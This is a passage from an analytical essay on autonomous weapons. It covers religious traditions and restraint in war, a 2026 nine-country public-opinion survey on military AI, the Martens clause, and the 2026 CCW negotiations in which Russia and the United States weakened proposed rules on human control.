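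This is good evidence that the opinions of comrades matter, but not that traditions do. A soldier who advises against an imaginary attack may also act differently in a real one. Instructors at Australia's Royal Military College once deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and were shocked when they heard the recordings. The bomb-maker experiment is probably a better guide to an officer who approves the launch of an autonomous weapon, since he may be rested and have a lawyer and colleagues nearby.

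The project found that the principles of Islamic law persuade Muslim soldiers much more than the law of war does. This supports teaching them the rule from Islamic sources, but it doesn't show that soldiers who learn it that way kill fewer civilians.

The Colombian comparison comes closer to measuring conduct. Both guerrilla movements were Marxist, but the smaller one, the ELN, also drew on Catholic liberation theology and said that war had to be humanised. The larger one, the FARC, preferred to end the war rather than humanise it. The FARC was sometimes two to four times as large as the ELN, but it committed seven times as many massacres of civilians. However, the ELN kidnapped almost as many people as the FARC, which was far more relative to its size. If Catholic values restrained the ELN's fighters, they restrained them from massacres but not from kidnapping.

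In 2012, two jihadist groups with much the same doctrine each took control of a region in northern Mali. Ansar Dine, in Kidal, relied on the existing Islamic judges, whose office was centuries old, and the judges endorsed a decision not to use corporal punishment. The group also banned forced marriage and the kidnapping of foreigners. MUJAO, in Gao, appointed its own judges. A resident recalled that thieves had their hands cut off and that unmarried people who had sex received a hundred lashes.

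People interviewed for the project gave the Kidal judges much of the credit for Ansar Dine's restraint. But Ansar Dine's fighters were mostly local Tuareg governing their own communities, and they may have listened to the judges because they already wanted to treat their neighbours well. MUJAO, by contrast, had recruited across the region and ruled an ethnically divided city. Ansar Dine was also less restrained outside Kidal, and its behaviour changed sharply after French troops arrested alleged sympathisers.

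### When religious authority loosens restraint

*Considerations and Guidance for the Humanitarian Engagement with Religious Leaders*, a later study by Cismas, Furlan and colleagues (2023), examined whether religious leaders influence armed groups and whether their interpretations can lead fighters to obey the law. It drew on more than 250 interviews about conflicts in Colombia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, northern Yemen and north-western Syria, with interviewees including religious leaders, aid workers, scholars and current or former fighters. The researchers' answer was "a resounding yes".

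They explain this influence partly by why fighters follow rules. A fighter may follow a rule because he fears punishment, because he wants to belong to a group that follows it, or because he has come to think it right. He is most likely to keep following it when nobody is watching if he thinks it right. Cismas and colleagues argue that religious leaders can instill this conviction more easily than courts or police can. One of their examples is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, which issued rules of engagement in 2006. The rules are based on Islamic law and broadly match the law of war, and the group's own religious scholars were closely involved.

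The same depth makes religious influence dangerous when a leader opposes restraint. In Myanmar, Ma Ba Tha, an ultra-nationalist Buddhist organisation, incited hatred of Muslims and kept its influence even after the country's official council of monks had disbanded it. Several scholars think it helped prepare the way for the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In October 2017, while the army was driving hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh, the revered monk Sitagu Sayadaw preached to officers at a training school. He retold a story that was already part of his tradition, from an old Sri Lankan chronicle called the *Mahavamsa*, in which a Buddhist king grieves over the enemies he has killed. Enlightened monks comfort him by saying the dead amounted to only one and a half human beings, because hardly any of them were Buddhists.

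In South Sudan, the same communities have both upheld restraints on violence and loosened them. Many Nuer believe that certain killings bring *nueer*, a spiritual pollution that can be deadly. Since the 1960s the prophet Gatdeang Dit has used his authority to stop Nuer herders from raiding their Dinka neighbours. But Terry and McQuinn report that in the 1990s a political leader argued that fighting the government did not carry the same spiritual danger as fighting other communities. In 2015, leaders called the opposing side's women and children "government", so that fighters need not spare them. A Nuer prophetess mobilised fighters for powerful men who gave her cattle.

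Some Nuer fighters loosened the norm without any leader's help. After decades of war with other Nuer, they felt too polluted for any ceremony to cleanse them and saw no point in holding back. A secular rule can fail in a similar way when a soldier already expects a life sentence and has no further punishment to fear.

### Why cause is hard to show

In April 2017 three armed forces fought over the South Sudanese town of Kodok and looted everything except the hospital. The Red Cross had sent messages to commanders on every side telling them to respect the hospital, but it concluded that they probably spared it largely because they wanted the population to stay. Similar messages had failed to protect hospitals elsewhere, and looters emptied the Red Cross compound in Kodok.

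Researchers can seldom show that a tradition restrained fighters, because they would have to know that an atrocity would have happened without it. Even the influence of one famous text is hard to trace. In 2015 Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most influential Shia cleric, published advice telling fighters to respect noncombatants and the bodies of the dead. The Red Cross project searched Twitter for signs of its influence and found little, though this is probably due more to the limits of Twitter as a source than to a lack of influence.

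The choice of cases adds to the problem, because Cismas and colleagues chose countries where religious leaders have influence in society. Their interviews can show how that influence works and that it sometimes leads to restraint, but not how often it does so in wars generally. The researchers also argue that religion alone does not explain a leader's influence, and point to money, ethnic ties and the course of the war as well. They interviewed too few people from national armies to draw many conclusions about them. This gap matters here because armies are the most likely buyers of advanced autonomous weapons.

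Bell had earlier found that American units in Iraq and Afghanistan used less violence against civilians when their officers had more intensive training in restraint. He allowed for differences in how well the officers led in combat, but the training was not assigned at random, so officers who received more of it may have differed in other ways. A better test would teach one set of units the law alone and a comparable set the law and its roots in their own traditions, then compare how both behaved on operations. No army seems to have done this. For now, it is reasonable to believe that appeals to tradition sometimes restrain fighters and work best when comrades and commanders agree, but the size of the effect is unknown.

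### Nine countries and six uses of military AI

The evidence on the wider public is easier to quantify. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people online between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to choose a theory to fit the results.

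Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and controlling a defence system that "detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control.

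| Country | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | System that destroys enemy units by itself | Agreement that machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
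| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The system that destroys enemy units by itself was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Cultures therefore agree on its ranking, but whether people on average accept or reject it depends on the midpoint of the scale, which Jungherr and colleagues report inconsistently. They give it as 3.5, which is half of seven, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. They also write that support for the autonomous system fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. That is true if the midpoint is 4, but support did not fall below 3.5 in any country.

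Even with the correct midpoint, the British result is close to neutral. Allowing for sampling error, the true British average could plausibly lie anywhere from about 3.75 to 4.03. In the other eight countries, the average respondent leaned slightly or clearly towards finding the system appropriate.

Yet people in all nine countries also agreed, mostly strongly, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Some may hold both views because they picture the defence system as a gun that shoots down drones, or assume that an officer who can switch it off is in control. Others may endorse the principle because it sounds right and not think further about it until they hear of a useful weapon. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but its results fit the classical material, where traditions agreed much more on principles than on how to judge particular cases.

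### Whether the disagreement is cultural

Jungherr and colleagues estimate that differences between the nine countries' average levels of support account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers on the six uses combined. The published averages imply about the same share for the autonomous system alone. Most of the variation is among people in the same country, so two Germans chosen at random will usually differ more over this weapon than the average German differs from the average Chinese respondent.

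The belief that AI is good for society best predicted support. Other things being equal, people who rated AI's benefits one point higher rated their support for the six uses almost half a point higher. Willingness to use military force was the next best predictor. Moral opposition to machines that kill was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a group. It predicted lower support for the autonomous system, but only about a quarter as strongly as belief in AI's benefits predicted higher support. Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more in favour of military AI. They may think their country needs a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it.

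China and Taiwan have the highest averages for the autonomous system, but Chinese traditions may not be the reason. People there also expect the most benefit from AI, and about half of the difference between countries in support for the six uses disappears once the researchers allow for such attitudes. Fear of a powerful neighbour might also explain Taiwan's average, but Finland borders Russia and has one of the lowest.

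Still, the 5% share for nationality does not measure the influence of culture as a whole. Jungherr and colleagues left religion out of their analysis, so they could not compare devout Catholics with secular Italians, or Buddhists with other people in Taiwan. They surveyed no Muslim-majority, African or South Asian country, which leaves out the publics that the defenders in Cairo and Delhi would be addressing. They also warn that people in different countries may use the scale differently, so small gaps between averages may mean nothing.

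The survey probably overstates public acceptance for two reasons. The weapon was a defence system, and people would presumably be less accepting of a drone that hunts soldiers. The averages in the table also leave out people who said they could not assess any of the six uses, from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and those who gave no ratings were more opposed in principle to machines that kill.

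### Earlier surveys

Some older polls reached the missing regions. In 2018 Ipsos, working for campaigners against autonomous weapons, asked people in 26 countries whether they supported or opposed the use of such weapons in war. About 61% were opposed and 22% in favour. Opposition was especially strong in Turkey, while about half of respondents in India were in favour. A repeat in 28 countries two years later found 62% opposed. These polls show that a Muslim-majority public can object strongly and that the objection is not universal, but they are out of date, because people answered them before chatbots became common and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made drones a daily news story.

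Respondents seem much more hostile to autonomous weapons in the Ipsos results than in those of 2026, but the two sets of figures can't establish whether opinion changed. Ipsos asked people whether they supported or opposed a whole class of weapons, while Jungherr and colleagues asked how appropriate one defensive system was. This difference in wording could account for much of the gap.

The Red Cross surveyed 17,000 people in 16 countries for a still older poll, "People on War", according to *Wars without limit and end*, an opinion piece in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. About two-thirds thought that it still made sense to limit how people fight. The result is encouraging, and it is sometimes cited as proof of a global consensus on limits in war, but someone who believes in limits may still think that an accurate autonomous weapon respects them.

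In a 2016 experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to develop autonomous weapons when he told them that other countries or armed groups were doing so. In a later experiment with Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons would make more mistakes than human operators, and much less on concern for the victims' dignity. Most of the Australian officer cadets whom Jai Galliott and colleagues surveyed were unwilling to serve alongside fully autonomous weapons, perhaps partly because such a weapon might shoot them.

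### The Martens clause

Public opinion would have some legal weight if it counted as evidence under the Martens clause. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, small and large states disagreed about whether people in occupied territory had a right to resist. As a compromise, Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, proposed that where the new treaty had no rule, people would remain protected by principles drawn from the usages of "civilized nations", the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 has a modern version, which replaces those usages with "established custom" and still refers to "the dictates of public conscience".

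Lawyers disagree about what the Martens clause does. On the narrowest reading, a state cannot argue that a weapon is lawful just because no treaty mentions it, since custom still applies. Others use the clause to choose between two possible interpretations of an existing rule. On the broadest reading, offending the public conscience is enough to make a weapon unlawful, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have relied on a similar argument. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought this reading had little historical support, because Martens had mainly wanted to end a diplomatic deadlock.

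The nearest precedent gives little support for treating opinion polls as evidence of public conscience. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, campaigners sent it millions of signed declarations of public conscience. The court called the Martens Clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not hold that public conscience made nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented and gave the clause more force than his colleagues did, but even he thought the court should look for the public conscience in authoritative sources, such as resolutions of the UN General Assembly.

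There is still a good argument for surveys, because the clause refers to the *public* conscience, while a General Assembly resolution records what governments think. Some governments do not let their people say in public that a weapon is wrong. An anonymous survey may be the only way to hear from them, though even then they may be careful about what they say.

A survey measures opinions, which are broader than conscience. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they make mistakes, but would welcome better ones, has made a prediction about technology. People may also accept the weapons because an enemy has them and still think them wrong. In the 2026 survey, Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, and the average answer leaned towards agreement in all nine countries, from 4.98 in China to 5.73 in Italy. In court, a campaigner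 could cite that question, and a defence ministry could cite the one about the defence system.

The campaigner's question is closer to the clause's subject because it is about what is right. But a dictate of conscience should also hold when following it means giving something up, and nobody asked these respondents whether they would still object if the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers or saved their own country's troops. The experiments with Americans suggest that many would not. Surveys are therefore modest evidence that the public conscience is uneasy about autonomous killing, but poor evidence that it forbids all of it. A stronger case would require people in Egypt, Nigeria and India, as well as in Europe and East Asia, to reject a specific weapon after hearing the best arguments for using it.

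## What states have agreed on autonomous weapons, and why they disagree

Governments uneasy about autonomous weapons have had to find wording that their rivals will also accept. On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, experts from the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a report on these weapons by consensus. Any of the convention's 128 member states, which include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, could have blocked it. The delegates had to "stop the clock" and finished in the early hours of 5 September.

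The report contains a "set of elements" for a future agreement. It is not a treaty, and the instructions given to the experts left open whether the agreement would be binding. A government could therefore accept wording it would refuse in a treaty. This makes the consensus weaker evidence of shared commitment than ratification would be.

### How the report describes the weapons

The expert group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if a person had set its target parameters.

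On the last day of the talks, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how to read the final version. According to a UN transcript, he said that what a system can do matters, not what its makers designed it to do. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would therefore count even if its makers expected crews to aim it by hand.

The chair also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out from a category of targets from which the weapon selects. Suppose an officer sees six tanks at a bridge and sends a drone to destroy those six. On his reading, the drone seems to fall outside the description. If she sends it up the valley to destroy any tank it finds, it falls inside. The distinction is roughly whether a commander has chosen the victims or only the kind of victim. It is less clear how this fits with the test of capability, since the same drone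 could fly both missions.

### Old rules and new ones

Much of the December draft restated rules that already bind armies. It prohibited attacks on civilians and the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, and it required users to respect distinction, proportionality and precaution. It also banned using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a later version of that clause as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

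Other provisions went further, and most of those did not survive.

| Provision in the drafts or proposals | Relation to existing norms | Outcome by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on civilians, no indiscriminate weapons | Restates discrimination | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law remain |
| Respect for proportionality and precaution | Restates both | Humanitarian law still applies |
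| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Mostly restates discrimination | Still in the text on the last day |
| No making or transfer of weapons that cannot comply | Goes further | Removed |
| No major change to a mission by the system itself | Goes further | Left for later talks |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | Goes further | Removed |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Goes further | Removed |
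| Use only against military objectives by nature | Goes further | Removed before July |
| No weapons that target people | Goes further | Proposed by the ICRC, not adopted |

The last two rows would have made the most difference to the people a weapon might kill. A tank is a military objective by nature, whatever its use. A civilian bus becomes one while it carries troops and stops being one when they get off. The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon is much more likely to hit the bus after the troops have left than to misidentify a tank. It also finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a serious risk of breaking the law, partly because some soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. Its proposed wording covers any system triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase from the treaty banning anti-personnel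 mines.

### The wording on human control

The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. It listed measures such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensuring that someone can deactivate the weapon in time. These limits would restrict where and when each attack could happen, much as the old precedents on traps and mangonels suggest.

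The adopted report keeps a requirement of this kind. In speeches before and after its adoption, the Turkish and American delegates called it "control and human judgment". In that word order, "human" describes only the judgment, which may be an accident of drafting. France's delegate took the report to confirm that human beings exercise control over autonomous systems, while Italy's said that they may exercise it "directly or indirectly".

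The report requires human control as a means of complying with the law. States have agreed on that reason but left out the moral one. If a machine someday complied better without a person, as Ronald Arkin hopes, the legal reason would no longer apply, but Pope Leo XIV's moral objection to delegating lethal decisions still would.

Türkiye limited its agreement further before it joined the consensus. Its delegate said that the report creates no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that the wording does not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye is not a party to the First Additional Protocol, so some duties that the treaty places on most other states do not bind it in the same way.

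### What negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch (2026) lists further losses in the final version, which drops all mention of the weapons' design and development. It also covers only international humanitarian law, where drafts had referred to international law in general. This leaves out human rights law, which governs police forces. The ICRC had warned that police might one day acquire such weapons.

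The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats were behind the deletions. It also found that they forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI (cited in IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) says they did much of the rewriting in the last 15 hours. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), adds that each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations could not keep up.

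The Post relied partly on anonymous sources, but other evidence supports its account. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained of important deletions and of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had made at the last minute, according to a transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

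Some of the cuts are defensible. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records In den Bosch acknowledging that some delegations thought terms in the draft had no agreed meaning in the law of war. A lawyer who may have to defend soldiers in court has reason to resist a duty of "explainability" if nobody can say how much explanation it requires. In den Bosch himself removed the paragraph on manufacture because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening existing duties. But none of this explains why the requirement for human review of targets was removed, since that requirement is easy enough to understand.

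It is also odd that the United States wanted some of these safeguards removed, because, as 凤凰网 notes, a 2023 Pentagon directive contains several provisions like those dropped from the UN text. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had published no new version. A government can rewrite its own directive at any time, without the agreement from other states that it would need to rewrite a treaty.

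### The November conference

The experts' report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which met from 16 to 20 November. Seven states had already asked for negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years.

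Support was broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had reported that 70 member states, a majority, favoured negotiating on the basis of the experts' text. By the middle of the conference week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Both counts come from supporters of a treaty, but a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), gives a similar figure of around 100.

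The convention works by consensus, however, so a majority cannot make decisions on its own. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other states continued informally to get around its veto.

The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets to show that they were disputed. On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain. Supporters of a treaty gave way in stages that night, first accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption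 of a protocol", then one without the presumption.

At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both phrases were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will report in 2028.

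In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Campaigners called it a delay. The decision does not rule out a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States can still block one in 2028.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty should pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008. But South Africa, which wanted a mandate to negotiate, warned at the preparatory meeting that moving the subject out of the convention would deepen divisions. A treaty written elsewhere could include a ban on targeting people, but it would probably bind few of the states most likely to build autonomous weapons.

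### The American position

At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate called the September report a "collective success" and praised its description of the weapons and its paragraphs on control and human judgment. The United States then asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. It thought the experts had not had enough time to work out how existing rules apply, or when a state should review a weapon after modifying it.

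The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, arguing that international law already governs these weapons. The ICRC replies that existing law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of autonomy.

A state that already obeys existing law would lose little by signing a treaty that only restates it. If the treaty would add something, a state relying on the argument from existing law has to explain why the addition is unnecessary. An American lawyer could answer that even a restatement carries risks, since courts may read new words in unexpected ways. This is a fair reason to draft carefully, but a weaker reason to prefer non-binding guidelines.

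The United States has also become less willing to join voluntary statements. In 2024 it was one of more than 60 countries that endorsed a "blueprint" at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the next summit, which SIPRI dates to February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the follow-up, and neither the United States nor China did. In June, the United States stayed away from the first UN meeting on military AI in general, according to Klare (2026).

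### What Washington and Beijing left unwritten

In the same month as the Geneva conference, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (November 2026), none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement.

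Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour, an officer who approves one every 20 seconds, or a commander who releases a swarm and doesn't supervise it afterward. The two countries made a better commitment in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was much narrower than Bessent's version, but the White House published it, so other people can quote it.

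China's position in Geneva is also ambiguous. It welcomed the experts' report, supported the development of rules and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Since 2018 it has favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them as weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that learn in unexpected ways. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

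### Whether positions follow traditions

In their speeches at the preparatory meeting in September, Austria, Britain, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, Panama, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States spoke about humanitarian law, consensus and mandates. None mentioned Augustine, the *siyar*, the Mahabharata or Mencius. If classical traditions explained what governments want, states with the same tradition should mostly agree, and their diplomats should sometimes appeal to it. The Holy See is the obvious exception, since its case rests on papal teaching.

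This silence is weak evidence that the traditions don't matter. Diplomats use arguments that other diplomats accept, and an Indian delegate who quoted Krishna would probably not persuade a Pakistani one. Taylor's kind of consensus could produce much the same silence, because each state could agree to the rules without stating its deeper reasons. The positions states take are better evidence of whether the traditions matter.

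| State | Main traditions | Position in 2026 | Military situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Islam | Wants binding rules | Nuclear-armed, with a larger rival in India |
| Egypt | Islam | Wants negotiations with a deadline | Imports much of its advanced weaponry |
| Türkiye | Islam | Opposes a binding instrument | Makes and exports armed drones |
| Ireland | Catholic Christianity | Co-sponsored negotiations | Neutral, with a small army |
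| France | Catholic Christianity | Wants binding and non-binding parts | Nuclear-armed arms exporter |
| Russia | Orthodox Christianity | Refused negotiations | Fighting a war with drones |
| India | Hinduism | Wants further deliberation | Nuclear-armed, with rivals in China and Pakistan |
| South Korea | Confucianism, Buddhism, Christianity | Resisted binding rules | Faces North Korea |

At least two of the three Muslim-majority states in the table hold incompatible positions. Pakistan told the November conference that the conference's decision would determine whether the convention remained credible, while Türkiye insists that the experts' work must not be a step towards a treaty. Both governments could find support in Islamic law, Pakistan in Muhammad and Rahmani's argument from legal capacity and Türkiye in the jurists' acceptance of the mangonel, but there is no sign that either government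 chose its position because of these texts.

The Holy See and the United States are a less closely matched pair. The Holy See, a party to the CCW since 1997, can speak for one church, while the United States has no official religion and its people follow many. Still, most Americans who belong to a religion are Christians, and the pope is an American, yet his call for binding rules did not change the US government's position.

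Catholicism looks more influential among the seven sponsors of negotiations, since all but New Zealand have Catholic majorities or a largely Catholic past. But Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also led the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, alongside Nigeria and South Africa, so their history of disarmament diplomacy may explain their position equally well. France, which has a Catholic past and nuclear weapons, wants something looser.

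States with very little tradition in common have voted together on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted in favour, nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Those five share no common religion or philosophy. The 163 do not necessarily all support a treaty, because the resolution did not say that the instrument had to be binding. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye did not vote against the resolution, but two EU diplomats listed all four among the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva three weeks later, Stanciuc reports.

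An earlier vote suggests that governments change their positions faster than traditions change. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States and Pakistan voted for it, India voted against, and Saudi Arabia, Iran and Türkiye abstained. That resolution was milder, since it mainly asked the secretary-general for a report, so the American votes of 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable. But the change in the American vote fits with the withdrawal from voluntary statements, and it happened within three years, without Americans adopting a new religious tradition.

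Regional declarations have also drawn support from states with different religious traditions. Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding instrument in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, as did West African states, including mostly Muslim Senegal and mostly Christian Ghana, in Freetown in April 2024. In 2026 the African Group at the CCW also backed a binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research. These declarations show that people of different faiths can support the same rule, but few of the governments that made them build advanced weapons, so they gave up little by supporting it.

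### Military capability and threat

The rival explanation is that states resist rules on weapons they have or expect to need. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, describes countries that have the technology as reluctant to accept a binding agreement. India's delegate came close to giving this explanation at the preparatory meeting by asking others to acknowledge that states "inhabit different security realities".

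The threats states face explain some positions that their traditions do not. The two Koreas share a Confucian and Buddhist past and have opposite political systems, yet neither welcomes binding rules, probably because each is armed against the other. South Korea developed an automated sentry gun for use along their border. Armenia, an ancient Christian country, asked the experts to address the transfer of autonomous military technology. It had lost a war in 2020 to Azerbaijan, whose drones came largely from Israel and Türkiye.

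Capability alone is a poor predictor of how states vote. Four of the five states that voted no in October have nuclear weapons, if one counts Israel, which has never admitted having them. But Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan also have them and did not vote no. A Seoul research institute, as summarised by 凤凰网, attributes the American and Russian position partly to their status as nuclear powers and permanent members of the Security Council. Britain, France and China have the same status, which weakens that explanation. The institute also cites the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight and Russia's distrust of rules led by the West. These reasons seem more useful because they are specific to the two governments.

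Pakistan is the hardest case for a simple version of the theory, since it has a large army, nuclear weapons and a dangerous neighbour, yet has called for a ban since 2013. A better version is based on relative capability. Pakistan may expect India, with its much larger economy, to win a race in autonomous weapons, which a ban would prevent. If so, its support is only a truce, or what Rawls calls a *modus vivendi*. Pakistan may also believe that the weapons are wrong. We can't tell these motives apart from a state's votes until the balance of capability changes.

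States' military capabilities and the threats they face therefore explain resistance to a treaty better than classical traditions do, and changes of government explain some of the remaining differences. The evidence is less clear about the supporters. Most of them have little to lose from a treaty, so we cannot tell from their votes whether they would still support one if they had more to lose.

### What opponents still have to claim

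Shared norms may influence even states that reject a treaty, by limiting what they can say in public. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI, and that human control is an important way to comply with it. Like Arkin, it also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States praised the paragraphs on human judgment. No government in that debate claimed a right to attack civilians or to let a machine kill without anyone being responsible.

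Such claims let critics question states about specific weapons. A journalist or a foreign minister can ask Russia how a particular drone is under human control, but it would be pointless to ask this of a state that denied any duty to control the drone.

But the pressure may come more from the Geneva Conventions than from anything older. States can also make these claims without honoring them. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to hunt civilians in the Kherson region of Ukraine. Human pilots controlled those drones, and Russia had accepted humanitarian law, but neither protected the civilians.

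It is harder for a state to claim that its weapons are under human control when others can check. Limits on how long a weapon may search, or a requirement that someone review its targets, would allow some checking. Russia accepts the principle of human control but told the meeting that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. An army could then count the order to launch a drone as control, however long the drone kept searching for targets, and no other government could cite an agreed rule that the army had broken.
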